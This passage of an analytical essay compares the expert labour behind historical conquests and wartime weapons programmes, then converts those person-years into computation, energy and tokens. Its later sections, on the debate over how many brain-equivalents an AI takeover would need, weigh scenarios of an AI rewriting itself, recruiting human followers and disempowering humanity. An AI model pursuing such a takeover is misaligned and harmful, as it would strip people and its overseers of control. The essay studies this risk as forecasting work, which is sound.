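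Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, but his case has a different weakness because he conquered much less. A critic of Kokotajlo's follow-up observed that the Portuguese became one minor power among many in India, and achieved little in Japan and less in China. Disease helped both campaigns that brought down empires, while Albuquerque's won a chain of ports without it. Three cases are too few to show whether disease made the difference, because the goals, the terrain and the opponents' weapons also differed.

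Even if the conquests depended on disorder, Kokotajlo's argument would still hold in a narrower form, since civil wars and rebellions are common. A small group with a modest advantage would need to be ready when one broke out, or be able to start one.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considered the objection that he had picked his cases because they succeeded. He replied that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each victory, and that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. He also said that he had predicted there must be a third story like those of Cortés and Pizarro, and then found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of until that morning. The prediction is respectable, but anyone who looks for a successful conqueror will find one, and looking only for successes leaves out everyone who failed.

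There were plenty of failures, several of them led by the same people:

| Expedition | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque at Aden, 1513 | well over 1,000 men | Failed to storm the walls and withdrew |
| Juan Ponce de León in Florida, 1521 | about 200 | Calusa warriors drove the colonists off and fatally wounded him |
| Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida, 1528 | about 300 who marched inland | Four survivors reached Mexico, eight years later |
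| Pedro de Alvarado in Ecuador, 1534–1535 | about 500 Spaniards and at least 1,184 Indigenous people | Many died crossing the Andes, and Spanish rivals had already claimed the region |
| Hernando de Soto in south-eastern North America, 1539–1543 | about 600 | About half died, including de Soto, and the rest left without founding a colony |

The leaders of the failed expeditions were usually experienced. Alvarado had been one of Cortés's leading captains, and de Soto had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa. Narváez had lost to a surprise attack by Cortés in 1520, with an army twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés himself did badly on later expeditions to Honduras and California, which Restall counts as evidence that his success in Mexico owed little to genius.

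The table is a selection that omits other successes, such as the conquests of Guatemala and of the Muisca people in what is now Colombia, so it cannot give a true rate of failure. But it shows how much failures might affect an estimate of labour. The three successful campaigns took between 25 and 65 person-years of planning each, on average. If the five failures each took as much, the eight attempts together required about 65 to 170 person-years of planning for each of the three successes.

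The failures also suggest that a small force needed its target to have a central government it could seize. Narváez, Ponce de León and de Soto went to regions with many independent chiefdoms and no emperor to capture. The Maya of Yucatán and Guatemala also lived in many separate states, and the last of their kingdoms held out until 1697. One of Kokotajlo's readers made a similar point about Africa and Brazil, where local people sometimes played rival Europeans off against each other and the lack of a central government made a quick takeover impossible. The empires were easier to conquer because they already collected taxes and raised armies for whoever controlled the centre, and had made enemies in doing so.

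### What kind of advantage so little thinking could bring

The three conquests are evidence that one particular task, gaining power over a divided or highly centralised society, takes little expert thinking when much of the strength needed is already there. Planning the conquests took tens of expert person-years, or perhaps one or two hundred if the allies' leaders and the failed expeditions are counted. That is close to the few hundred person-years behind the wartime codebreaking breakthroughs, and far less than the Manhattan Project took.

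The figure would be misleading for an advantage that depends on new technology. Cortés and Pizarro invented no weapon that decided their campaigns. They used equipment and methods that others had developed over a very long time, against opponents who had never encountered such things. A modern AI project could inherit published knowledge just as easily, but so could its rivals. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay on the same analogy, acknowledges that the comparison also assumes competing AI systems with differing interests, none of which quickly gains an overwhelming lead.

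Establishing control took much longer than winning the first victories. The Spaniards held Cusco within about two years of landing in Peru but needed almost forty more to end Inca resistance. Kokotajlo answers that the important moment is when the defeated lose any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. By that standard the conquests were quick. They were also regional, and even Albuquerque, who had the most ambitious plan of the three, failed to close the Red Sea to his competitors.

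## Large programmes that decided little

Counting the failed expeditions more than doubled the estimated planning behind each successful Spanish or Portuguese conquest. Estimates for modern weapons programmes need the same correction, and it could be much larger. If twenty governments each spent 10,000 expert person-years on a new weapon and only two of the weapons transformed a war, each success would have taken 100,000 person-years on average.

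Nobody can make this correction exactly, because governments start many more weapons programmes than people remember. According to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Hitler realised in 1942 that he would lose a long war on two fronts, and he ordered many experimental weapons, hoping that at least one might save him. Few of them are famous. But four large programmes of the Second World War left good enough records to compare with the atomic bomb and codebreaking. Germany gained very little from its V-2 rocket and its uranium research. The American B-29 bomber and microwave radar were very useful, but neither decided the war alone.

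### The V-2 rocket

The V-2, the first ballistic missile, could carry a one-tonne warhead about 320 km. The German army approved the concept in 1936, and the next year it opened a research centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Germany first attacked Paris and London with the missile on 8 September 1944. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, it reached nearly 4,000 miles per hour and fell without any warning noise. The Allies had no way to shoot it down.

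The historian Michael Neufeld puts the cost of the V-2 programme at around two billion marks in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*. That was about $500 million, or roughly a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost, but Germany's economy was much smaller, so the burden was nearly as heavy. At the Manhattan Project's average of $7,700 per person-year, $500 million would have paid for 65,000 person-years. German labour was cheaper, and camp prisoners received no wages, so the true number of person-years could be three times as high.

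The expert share is harder to estimate. Neufeld describes a programme that employed hundreds of people and later thousands, with help from university institutes after 1939. If an average of 500 to 1,500 of them were scientists and engineers between 1937 and 1944, they supplied about 4,000 to 11,000 expert person-years. That range overlaps the Manhattan Project's 7,000 to 30,000.

Much of the other labour was forced. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) reports that Germany had seven million foreign workers in 1944 and that they were a normal part of the war economy. The rocket programme also used concentration-camp prisoners. Its engineers later blamed the SS, but the University of Alabama in Huntsville cites an April 1943 memo in which Arthur Rudolph, the chief production engineer, recommended using prisoners. After British bombers hit Peenemünde that August, production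 moved into tunnels near Nordhausen. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the camp there, Mittelbau-Dora, and about 20,000 died, though not all of them worked on rockets.

German crews fired about 3,200 V-2s, mostly at London and Antwerp. The attacks killed an estimated 9,000 people, fewer than died making the weapon. In London, each missile killed two people on average.

The V-2 had little military effect because each missile carried so little explosive. All the warheads together weighed about as much as the bombs B-29s could carry in 350 flights, and a bomber, unlike a missile, could be used again. The V-2 was also inaccurate. In March 1945 the Germans fired eleven at a bridge over the Rhine, and all of them missed. British intelligence made the aim worse by having double agents report that rockets were flying past London, and more than half of those aimed at the city fell short. Each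 missile cost about as much as a fighter aircraft, which the German forces needed far more.

In his memoirs Walter Dornberger, the army officer in charge, blamed Hitler's doubts for holding up the programme until July 1943, and many popular histories repeated that the V-2 came too late. Neufeld went through the programme's files and found that the disputes over priority had delayed it by a few months at most. The real obstacle was the engineering. In the winter of 1943–44 the missiles were still breaking up as they fell back through the atmosphere, so starting production earlier would have yielded defective weapons. Even a reliable V-2 in 1942 would have carried only one tonne of explosive.

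An article in the New York Review of Books attributes the army's decision to build the missile to rivalry with the air force, which already had jet aircraft and guided missiles. Neufeld thinks people exaggerate that conflict, since the two services built Peenemünde together. He gives more weight to the artillery officers who ran the army. They saw the missile as a bigger gun and overestimated what it would do, as they had with the gun that shelled Paris in 1918. They also believed, without good evidence, that they were in a missile race with the United States.

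### The German uranium project

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and German officials were sponsoring research on its uses by the following April. At the project's peak in 1942, about 70 scientists worked on it, about 40 of them for more than half their time. That suggests between 200 and 400 expert person-years over the whole war. The Germans spent about eight million marks, or $2 million, roughly a thousandth of what the Americans spent. At 10,000 marks per person-year, the bottom of the range implied by the V-2 estimates, that sum would have paid for about 800 person-years of work of all kinds.

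The German scientists never built a working reactor. Their last attempt, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch in early 1945, used 1.5 tonnes each of uranium and heavy water. It fell short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Chicago laboratory had achieved in December 1942.

Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the Allied investigation into the German nuclear project, blamed much of its failure on scientific mistakes. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor, because his sample was impure. The project depended instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943. After the war the British secretly recorded ten German scientists at Farm Hall, in England. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading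 physicist, first guessed that a bomb would need about a tonne of uranium-235, which was far too much. He worked out a much better answer within days, which suggests that he had not studied the problem carefully before.

The historian Mark Walker stresses the army's decision about priorities early in 1942, when it concluded that nuclear weapons could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The decision was reasonable given what the officers expected, and they were right about the timing, since Germany surrendered before even the Americans had a bomb. The journalist Thomas Powers has argued that Heisenberg deliberately held the work back for moral reasons. Most historians reject this theory, and it fits badly with the Farm Hall recordings, in which the scientists sounded astonished that a bomb was possible at all.

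Germany also lacked the means to build a plant like Oak Ridge, which would have needed tens of thousands of construction workers and a great deal of steel in a country under heavy bombing. Even the rocket programme had struggled to get enough of either. In November 1939 Hitler cut Peenemünde's steel quota from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month.

Priorities and resources explain Germany's failure better than its mistakes do. The Americans made mistakes too, but they had enough people to check one another's measurements and enough money to try several methods at once. Only about 40 German scientists gave the project most of their time, so one bad measurement could misdirect it for years. Germany spent 250 times as much on the V-2. Because the German project was never a large effort, its failure is weak evidence about how often large efforts fail.

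### The B-29 bomber

The B-29, which carried the atomic bomb to Hiroshima, cost about twice as much as the Manhattan Project. Nuclear Companion's *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?* gives a total of $3.7 billion for 3,943 aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists' page *B-29 Superfortress* describes the aircraft as a generation ahead of every other heavy bomber of the war. It had a pressurised cabin for high altitudes and gun turrets that the crew aimed by remote control. Most importantly, it could carry a large load across the Pacific.

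Each of the first 100 aircraft took 157,000 hours of work to build. The next hundred took 78,000 hours each and the third hundred 57,000, and by 1944 the figure was down to 30,000. If every aircraft after the first 300 took 30,000 hours, assembly used about 139 million hours, or 55,000 person-years. This excludes work on the engines, other components supplied separately, and the modifications many bombers needed after they left the factory. At the Manhattan Project's cost per person-year, the full $3.7 billion would represent 480,000 person-years.

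Development before the first flight in September 1942 cost about $9 million, enough for roughly 1,200 person-years at the same rate. Solving later problems and organising production took many more person-years. If engineers did 4% of all the work, which is a high assumption, the total would be about 19,000 expert person-years. The total could therefore be anywhere from 1,000 to 20,000.

The B-29 gave the United States a better way of using weapons it already had, but it worked only with suitable bases. In 1944 the bombers attacked Japan from China, and other aircraft had to fly in all their fuel and bombs over the Himalayas. The campaign became far more destructive after American forces captured the Mariana Islands. From there, B-29s burned much of Tokyo and dozens of other cities in 1945 and dropped both atomic bombs. The estimate of 220,000 person-years for the Manhattan Project leaves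 out nearly all the work of developing and building the B-29, though the bomb would have been of little use against Japan without the aircraft.

### Radar at the Radiation Laboratory

By 1939 Britain, Germany and the United States had each developed radar in secret, and each thought it might be the only country to have it. Their sets used long radio waves. Microwaves would allow smaller antennas and sharper beams, but nobody could generate them with enough power. US Army researchers had tried microwave radar in the 1930s but could detect a ship at only 3,000 feet, and had given up by 1936.

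In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists in Birmingham, invented the cavity magnetron, which produced about a thousand times as much microwave power as competing devices. The British gave one to the Americans that September, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up the Radiation Laboratory to exploit it. The laboratory's first test set picked up echoes from the Boston skyline on 4 January 1941, less than two months after its first group meeting.

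The laboratory had about 30 physicists at the end of 1940, more than a thousand employees at the end of 1942 and 3,897 in August 1945. If it grew steadily between those dates, its staff worked about 6,500 person-years in total. At the peak, 1,189 of the employees were scientists or engineers, just under a third. The share was probably higher at first, so a fair estimate is 2,000 to 3,000 expert person-years, at least as many as at Los Alamos. Manufacturers also built about $1.35 billion worth of equipment to the laboratory's designs. At $7,700 per person-year, that would add about 175,000 person-years.

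This work improved almost everything the Allies did. One radar set could automatically follow an aircraft and aim anti-aircraft guns at it. It helped shoot down the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that Germany used against London alongside the V-2. Radar in aircraft found U-boats on the surface. In January and February 1942, American army aircraft without it had attacked only four submarines in 8,000 hours of flying. A navigation group of just 73 people developed Loran, a system of radio beacons that eventually covered about 30% of the Earth's surface.

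Radar affected many more battles than the atomic bomb did, so veterans of the laboratory had a point when they said that the bomb ended the war but radar won it. Still, it is hard to name a campaign that microwave radar decided alone, because it worked through aircraft, guns and ships, and the Germans had radar as well.

### Comparing the cases

In this table, R marks a figure that participants or officials recorded and E marks an estimate. The table lists cases from most to least expert labour, though several ranges overlap.

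| Case | Expert person-years | Total person-years | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 7,000–30,000 (E) | 220,000 (E) | 3 years (R) | Atomic bombs and a four-year monopoly |
| Soviet bomb | Several thousand or more (E) | Not known | 4 years (R) | Ended the American monopoly |
| B-29 bomber | 1,000–20,000 (E) | 55,000–480,000 (E) | 5 years (R) | Long-range bombing of Japan |
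| Allied codebreaking, daily work | 5,000–12,000 (E) | 47,000 (E), without most interception | 6 years (R) | Large help in several campaigns |
| V-2 rocket | 4,000–11,000 (E) | 65,000–200,000 (E) | 9 years (R) | Little military effect |
| Radiation Laboratory | 2,000–3,000 (E) | 6,500 (E), or about 180,000 with manufacturing | 5 years (R) | Better weapons of many kinds |
| Allied codebreaking, first breaks | A few hundred (E) | Little more (E) | 11 years (R) | Made the daily work possible |
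| German uranium project | 200–400 (E) | 800 (E) | 6 years (R) | No working reactor |
| Portuguese in the Indian Ocean | 35–105 (E) | 7,000 (E), European soldiers only | 7 years (R) | Control of several major ports |
| Conquest of Peru | 27–50 (E) | Not known | 7 years (R) | Fall of the Inca empire |
| Conquest of Mexico | 13–38 (E) | 16,000–41,000 (E), allied warriors in the siege only | 2.5 years (R) | Fall of the Aztec empire |
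| Nth Country Experiment | 3 (R) | Not known | 3 years (R) | A bomb design on paper |

The amount of expert labour is a poor predictor of the outcome. The V-2 may have taken as much as the atomic bomb but decided little, and the German uranium project took several times as much as the conquest of Mexico. Labour is a better predictor among programmes with the same goal. Both countries that built a bomb in the 1940s probably used thousands of expert person-years, while Germany used a few hundred and never got a reactor working. Each problem seems to require its own minimum amount of expert work, and doing more than that does not guarantee an advantage.

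Much of the difference between the V-2 and the atomic bomb came from the choice of problem. The Manhattan Project used at most about eight times as much expert labour as the V-2 programme, yet all the V-2s fired carried only about a seventh as much explosive energy as the Nagasaki bomb. Each missile had a one-tonne warhead, so anybody could have calculated the total payload in advance. In late 1939 the army was planning for 500 missiles a year, and Neufeld thinks it should have been clear from the start that so few could not justify the effort. A few days of careful thought about the weapon's purpose might have been more useful than years of work on its engine.

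It is easier to choose the right programme in hindsight, though. Dornberger called the rocket a "perhaps decisive weapon" in 1939 and warned that foreign armies were developing their own. The Americans who urged their government to build an atomic bomb made a similar argument about Germany. Both were wrong about how far their rivals had got, but the atomic bomb mattered anyway because fission released as much energy as the Americans had hoped.

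Timing made an equally large difference to microwave radar, which was a dead end in 1936 and a working device in 1941. The V-2 also became more important later. American and Soviet engineers built on it after the war, and a one-tonne payload was plenty once nuclear warheads were small enough to fit on a missile.

A dozen cases are too few to separate luck from good judgement, and the table still over-represents successes. Of the six programmes that used at least a thousand expert person-years, only the Manhattan Project, and perhaps codebreaking, produced something the enemy had no equivalent of and could not quickly counter. Even that success rate is probably too high, because most failures are less famous than the V-2 and so are easier to leave out. By Brookings' figures, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks as on the atomic bomb, yet hardly anyone cites tank design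 as an example of how much thinking a decisive advantage takes.

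## Converting person-years into computation, energy and AI running time

A developer that wanted AI systems to do the expert work of a wartime programme would pay for chips and electricity instead of salaries. To estimate how much it might need, this section uses 5,000 expert person-years and 200,000 person-years of all kinds of work. The smaller figure is within the estimates for the V-2 and for daily codebreaking, and slightly below the lowest estimate for the Manhattan Project. The larger figure is close to the Manhattan Project's total, and would be relevant only if AI also had to replace the thinking of every carpenter and plant operator.

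These figures can be converted into arithmetic, energy or text. The three methods rest on different assumptions, and their results differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Computation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number it does each second. Brains do not work in FLOP, so the conversion needs an estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His main method, estimating how much computation would model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁵ in the middle. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts a brain's computation over 30 years at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, which works out at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

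A brain-equivalent is the hardware assumed to do one brain's thinking in real time. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 3.2×10²² FLOP in a year of 31.6 million seconds. So 5,000 person-years come to 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, and 200,000 to 6.3×10²⁷. (These totals charge for nights and weekends. Counting only 2,000 working hours a year would make them about four times smaller.)

The 5,000 expert person-years would take no more computation than AI companies already use to train a single model. The largest known training run, according to a mid-2026 summary by the research group Epoch AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The 5,000 person-years would take about a third of that, and the 200,000 about thirteen times that. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thirteenfold increase takes roughly a year and a half.

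Data centres can do this much arithmetic fairly quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month. At that rate, it could have done the arithmetic for 5,000 person-years in about eleven days, and for 200,000 in about fifteen months. Lee expected Colossus 2 in Tennessee to have more than double that capacity by the end of 2026, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. The Wisconsin site would need about 40 days to do the arithmetic for 200,000 person-years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026.

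These conversions assume that somebody has written software that uses the hardware as well as a brain uses its neurons. Carlsmith warned that such software might be very hard to create. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) raised a more basic difficulty, that FLOP/s and synaptic operations are not interchangeable. A computer's FLOP/s is a measurable output, since anyone can give the computer a million pairs of numbers and count the results, but synaptic operations correspond to no comparable output. The commenter thought Carlsmith had been careful about this. His method yields an amount of computation that is probably enough, and the most computationally efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's.

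Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain's workings imply for AI, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what AGI would need and argues for modestly reducing Carlsmith's estimate. He also thinks that the brain has learned no more than about 100 billion bits, although it has about 100 trillion synapses. If he is right, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely to be too high than too low.

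### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, 5,000 person-years take 100 kilowatt-years, or 100 kilowatts for a year, and 200,000 person-years take 4 megawatt-years. No AI system comes close to that efficiency. But people need much more than 20 watts to keep a brain working. The American food system alone uses about 500 gigawatts, or roughly 1,500 watts per person.

A more cautious figure comes from the comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where Cannell supposed that matching one brain might take ten graphics processors (the chips used for most AI) and 10 kilowatts. At that rate, the 5,000 person-years of expert work would take 50 megawatt-years, and the full 200,000 person-years would take 2 gigawatt-years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That much power would supply the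 energy for the expert work in about ten days and for all 200,000 person-years in a little over a year.

Ten kilowatts is a pessimistic assumption if we count only raw arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the chip researchers use as a benchmark for AI hardware, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision commonly used for training, which equals Carlsmith's middle figure for one brain. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so each used about 1.1 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the data centre.

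Cannell allowed more than that because a chip must fetch numbers from memory as well as do arithmetic. In a discussion under *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he estimated that a graphics processor uses about 10⁻¹¹ joules to fetch one 8-bit number. Fetching 10¹⁴ of them a second would take a kilowatt, not counting the arithmetic. The brain avoids most of this energy demand by storing its information at the synapses that use it.

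The physical minimum for energy use is far lower than any of these figures. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is 1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. If each FLOP erased one bit, the 6.3×10²⁷ FLOP for 200,000 person-years would need at least 1.8×10⁷ joules, or 5 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in a couple of hours. Two gigawatt-years is 3.5 billion times that minimum.

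No practical machine would get near that limit. Cannell argues that fast, reliable computing needs many times the minimum energy, and that an accurate 8-bit multiplication in analogue circuits takes about 100,000 charge carriers or switches. Several readers disputed how far such requirements apply. Even if every operation used 100,000 times the Landauer minimum, the larger total would take about 500 megawatt-hours, or about 1/35,000 of 2 gigawatt-years.

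### Text

The third conversion is based on words rather than on the brain. Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, judging by the speed of an internal monologue. That is 6,000 tokens an hour, or 12 million in a working year of 2,000 hours. At that rate, 5,000 person-years come to 60 billion tokens, and 200,000 person-years come to 2.4 trillion.

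At the price Aschenbrenner quotes for GPT-4 Turbo, $0.03 per thousand tokens, the expert work would cost $1.8 million and the larger total $72 million. These figures cover only the cost of producing the text, since GPT-4 Turbo could not have designed an atomic bomb.

The assumed speed of thought is uncertain. Cannell infers a rate of about ten tokens a second from how fast neurons fire, which is six times Aschenbrenner's rate. The larger uncertainty is whether a token from a model is worth as much as a token of an expert's thinking. People do a lot of thinking that never becomes words, and a model may write out many attempts at a problem and discard all but one.

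The estimate depends heavily on the method. A language model does roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). A very large model using a trillion parameters would do about 2×10¹² FLOP per token, so 60 billion tokens would take 1.2×10²³ FLOP. That is about 1,300 times less than the 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP that the first method gives for imitating the experts' brains.

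The two answers would agree if the model had to write 1,300 tokens for every token an expert thinks. That ratio is not outlandish for a hard problem on which most attempts fail, but nobody can derive it from first principles. Finding it requires measuring what AI systems have accomplished and how much text they needed.

| Conversion | 5,000 person-years | 200,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP | 6.3×10²⁷ FLOP |
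| Energy, at 20 watts per brain | 100 kilowatt-years | 4 megawatt-years |
| Energy, at 10 kilowatts per brain-equivalent | 50 megawatt-years | 2 gigawatt-years |
| Text, at 100 tokens a minute | 60 billion tokens | 2.4 trillion tokens |

### The historical cases, converted

The same rates give these figures for the expert work in some of the historical cases:

| Case | Expert person-years | FLOP | Energy at 10 kilowatts | Tokens |
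|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | 3 | 9×10²² | 30 kilowatt-years | 36 million |
| Conquest of Mexico, Spanish planners | 13–38 | 4×10²³ to 1.2×10²⁴ | 130–380 kilowatt-years | 160–460 million |
| Los Alamos | 1,000–2,000 | 3×10²⁵ to 6×10²⁵ | 10–20 megawatt-years | 12–24 billion |
| Allied codebreaking, daily work | 5,000–12,000 | 1.6×10²⁶ to 3.8×10²⁶ | 50–120 megawatt-years | 60–144 billion |
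| Manhattan Project | 7,000–30,000 | 2.2×10²⁶ to 9.5×10²⁶ | 70–300 megawatt-years | 84–360 billion |

The highest figure in the last row is 10,000 times the first row's. The choice of historical case therefore affects the result about as much as the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, which also spans a factor of 10,000.

Codebreaking is hard to convert because machines did much of the searching. If 200 bombes replaced 20,000 clerks, imitating the clerks' brains for a year would take 6×10²⁶ FLOP, more than all the expert work in that row. But a modern chip running an ordinary program could finish one of Colossus's 21-minute runs in well under a second. Counting brains greatly exaggerates the computation needed for purely repetitive work, including that of many of the clerks and human calculators in the 200,000.

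### What a thousandfold error would change

OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were about 10% to 15% of the world's AI hardware, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A Stanford report cited in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million by early 2026.

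The table below shows how long each stock of chips would need if one H100 does the work of one brain. The last two rows give the times if the true requirement is a thousand times higher.

| Work | OpenAI's hardware, end of 2025 | World's AI hardware, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 person-years | 26 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 200,000 person-years | 43 days | 4 days |
| 5 million person-years | 3 years | 3.5 months |
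| 200 million person-years | 118 years | 12 years |

The times hold only if every chip works at full speed on nothing else. Real systems often reach a third of that speed or less, so tripling every entry would be more realistic. The times also depend on the work being perfectly divisible, as if 1.7 million experts could have designed the bomb in a day.

If the expert work were a thousand times larger than estimated, that would change who could do it and how soon. The resulting 5 million person-years would occupy OpenAI's hardware for several years, though the company is adding chips quickly and the world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025. The work would require about 300 times the FLOP of the Grok 4 training run, a level that training runs would reach after three and a half more years of growth at the recent rate. Measured as text, the work would be 60 trillion tokens, costing $1.8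 billion at the GPT-4 Turbo price.

An error of the same size in the larger total would make the work infeasible. At 10 kilowatts per brain-equivalent, 200 million person-years would need 2 terawatt-years, about 200 times the energy that all the AI chips in the world would use running for a year. So it matters a great deal whether an AI project has to replace only the experts. An error in the other direction would reduce the 5,000 expert person-years to a minute or two of OpenAI's computing.

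### The argument over ten billion brains

In 2023 Cannell and his critics gave very different figures for how many brains a takeover would need. In his essay, Cannell attacked a scenario he attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI. In that scenario, an AI system reaches human level, rewrites its own software, becomes enormously more efficient, develops molecular machinery and kills everybody within days or hours. The scenario works only if brains are inefficient computers that leave plenty of room for improvement. Yudkowsky had written that the brain was about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, but Cannell thought the brain was close to the best that practical hardware could do.

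A reader asked Cannell why the power budget mattered, given how much energy humanity already produces. Cannell replied that if a superintelligence able to kill humanity needed the computing power of 10 billion human brains, and matching each brain took ten graphics processors and 10 kilowatts, it would need 100 billion processors and a 100-terawatt power plant. He put world production at less than 5 terawatts. He added that the millionfold improvement Yudkowsky expected from nanotechnology would reduce the requirement to 100,000 processors and 100 megawatts, which is why much of his essay concerned whether that improvement was possible.

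Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had already objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. He thought one power plant could probably run something capable of disempowering humanity, even if Cannell was right about efficiency. Another commenter said that nobody would now defend the figure of 10 billion brains and that it was at least five orders of magnitude too high, which would mean 100,000 brains or fewer. The same commenter thought that simulating even 10 million people would probably be enough, and that an AI could do far better by avoiding the waste of coordinating through a global economy. Someone else pointed out that most human brains are busy driving, stacking shelves or relaxing, not working on the problems in question.

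Cannell then explained that his number was an estimate of the intellectual work needed to create an entirely new and much better kind of computing hardware. He thought this work was vaguely comparable to all the work accumulated in today's chip factories. He distinguished it from the minimum intelligence needed to take over the world, which would "probably require less". He was criticising the idea that an AI system could quickly make itself more intelligent than all of humanity.

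Byrnes made the lowest estimate, in the discussion about the prize for checking Cannell's analysis. He said efficiency hardly mattered, because an AI server could use a thousand times as much power as a brain and its electricity would still cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. He added that the world would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity. He then cited an earlier essay in which Cannell had calculated that Nvidia's 2021 output was equivalent to 5 million brains, which seemed to Byrnes plenty for a takeover. When Cannell answered that chips with enough memory were much scarcer, Byrnes cut the figure to 5,000 brains and said that would also be enough, noting that Hitler and Stalin "had one each".

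Much of this disagreement comes from leaving out time. A number of brains gives a rate of work, which must be multiplied by time to get person-years. Ten billion brain-equivalents would do all the labour of the Manhattan Project, including that of construction workers, in about twelve minutes. In a year, they would do as much as the world's roughly ten million researchers could do in a thousand years.

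For a takeover, the historical totals support Cannell's critics by a wide margin. Five thousand brain-equivalents running for a year would supply 5,000 person-years, about the low estimate for daily codebreaking. A hundred thousand would supply more than three times the highest estimate for the Manhattan Project's experts. Even if dominating every rival took a hundred times as much expert thinking as winning one war, the requirement would be well below 10 billion brain-equivalents.

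Byrnes's example of Hitler and Stalin is less convincing than his number, because people in their parties, armies and ministries did a great deal of thinking for them. Counting only the dictator's brain is like counting Cortés but not his captains or the Tlaxcalans. An AI system might recruit followers too, and then the number of brain-equivalents it ran would be a poor measure of the thinking done on its behalf.

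Cannell's figure is more reasonable for the problem he had in mind, which was developing a new computing technology within a day. In that time, 10 billion brains would contribute 27 million person-years, which is not an absurd guess for the total work behind modern chipmaking. Over a year, 27 million brain-equivalents could do the same work. At 10 kilowatts each, they would need 270 gigawatts, which is huge but far below 100 terawatts. So his argument counts against an explosion within hours, but much less against one that takes a year or two.

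The prize contest did not settle any of this, because the judge rewarded technical arguments and set aside general ones about doom. Byrnes was among the winners. The judge, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, became much more sceptical of Cannell's physics but still thought many of his points about the design of brains and computers were sensible.

### Forecasts of AI research labour

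Several researchers have estimated how much expert labour AI systems could supply once they were good enough. Aschenbrenner expected leading developers to have tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's A100, an older model than the H100, by 2027. If each chip cost about $1 an hour and a dollar bought 33,000 tokens, the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. At 6,000 tokens for an hour of human thought, that would match about 200 million researchers working day and night. He reserved half the chips for experiments, which left the equivalent of 100 million researchers.

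A fleet of that size would write the 60 billion tokens for 5,000 expert person-years in six minutes, and the 2.4 trillion tokens for 200,000 person-years in four hours. A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses a calculation by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which k³ copies of a model can be exchanged for one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k equal to 5, a developer could replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. If the models already worked at five times human speed, 100 million copies could be exchanged for about a million, each working at more than 100 times human speed.

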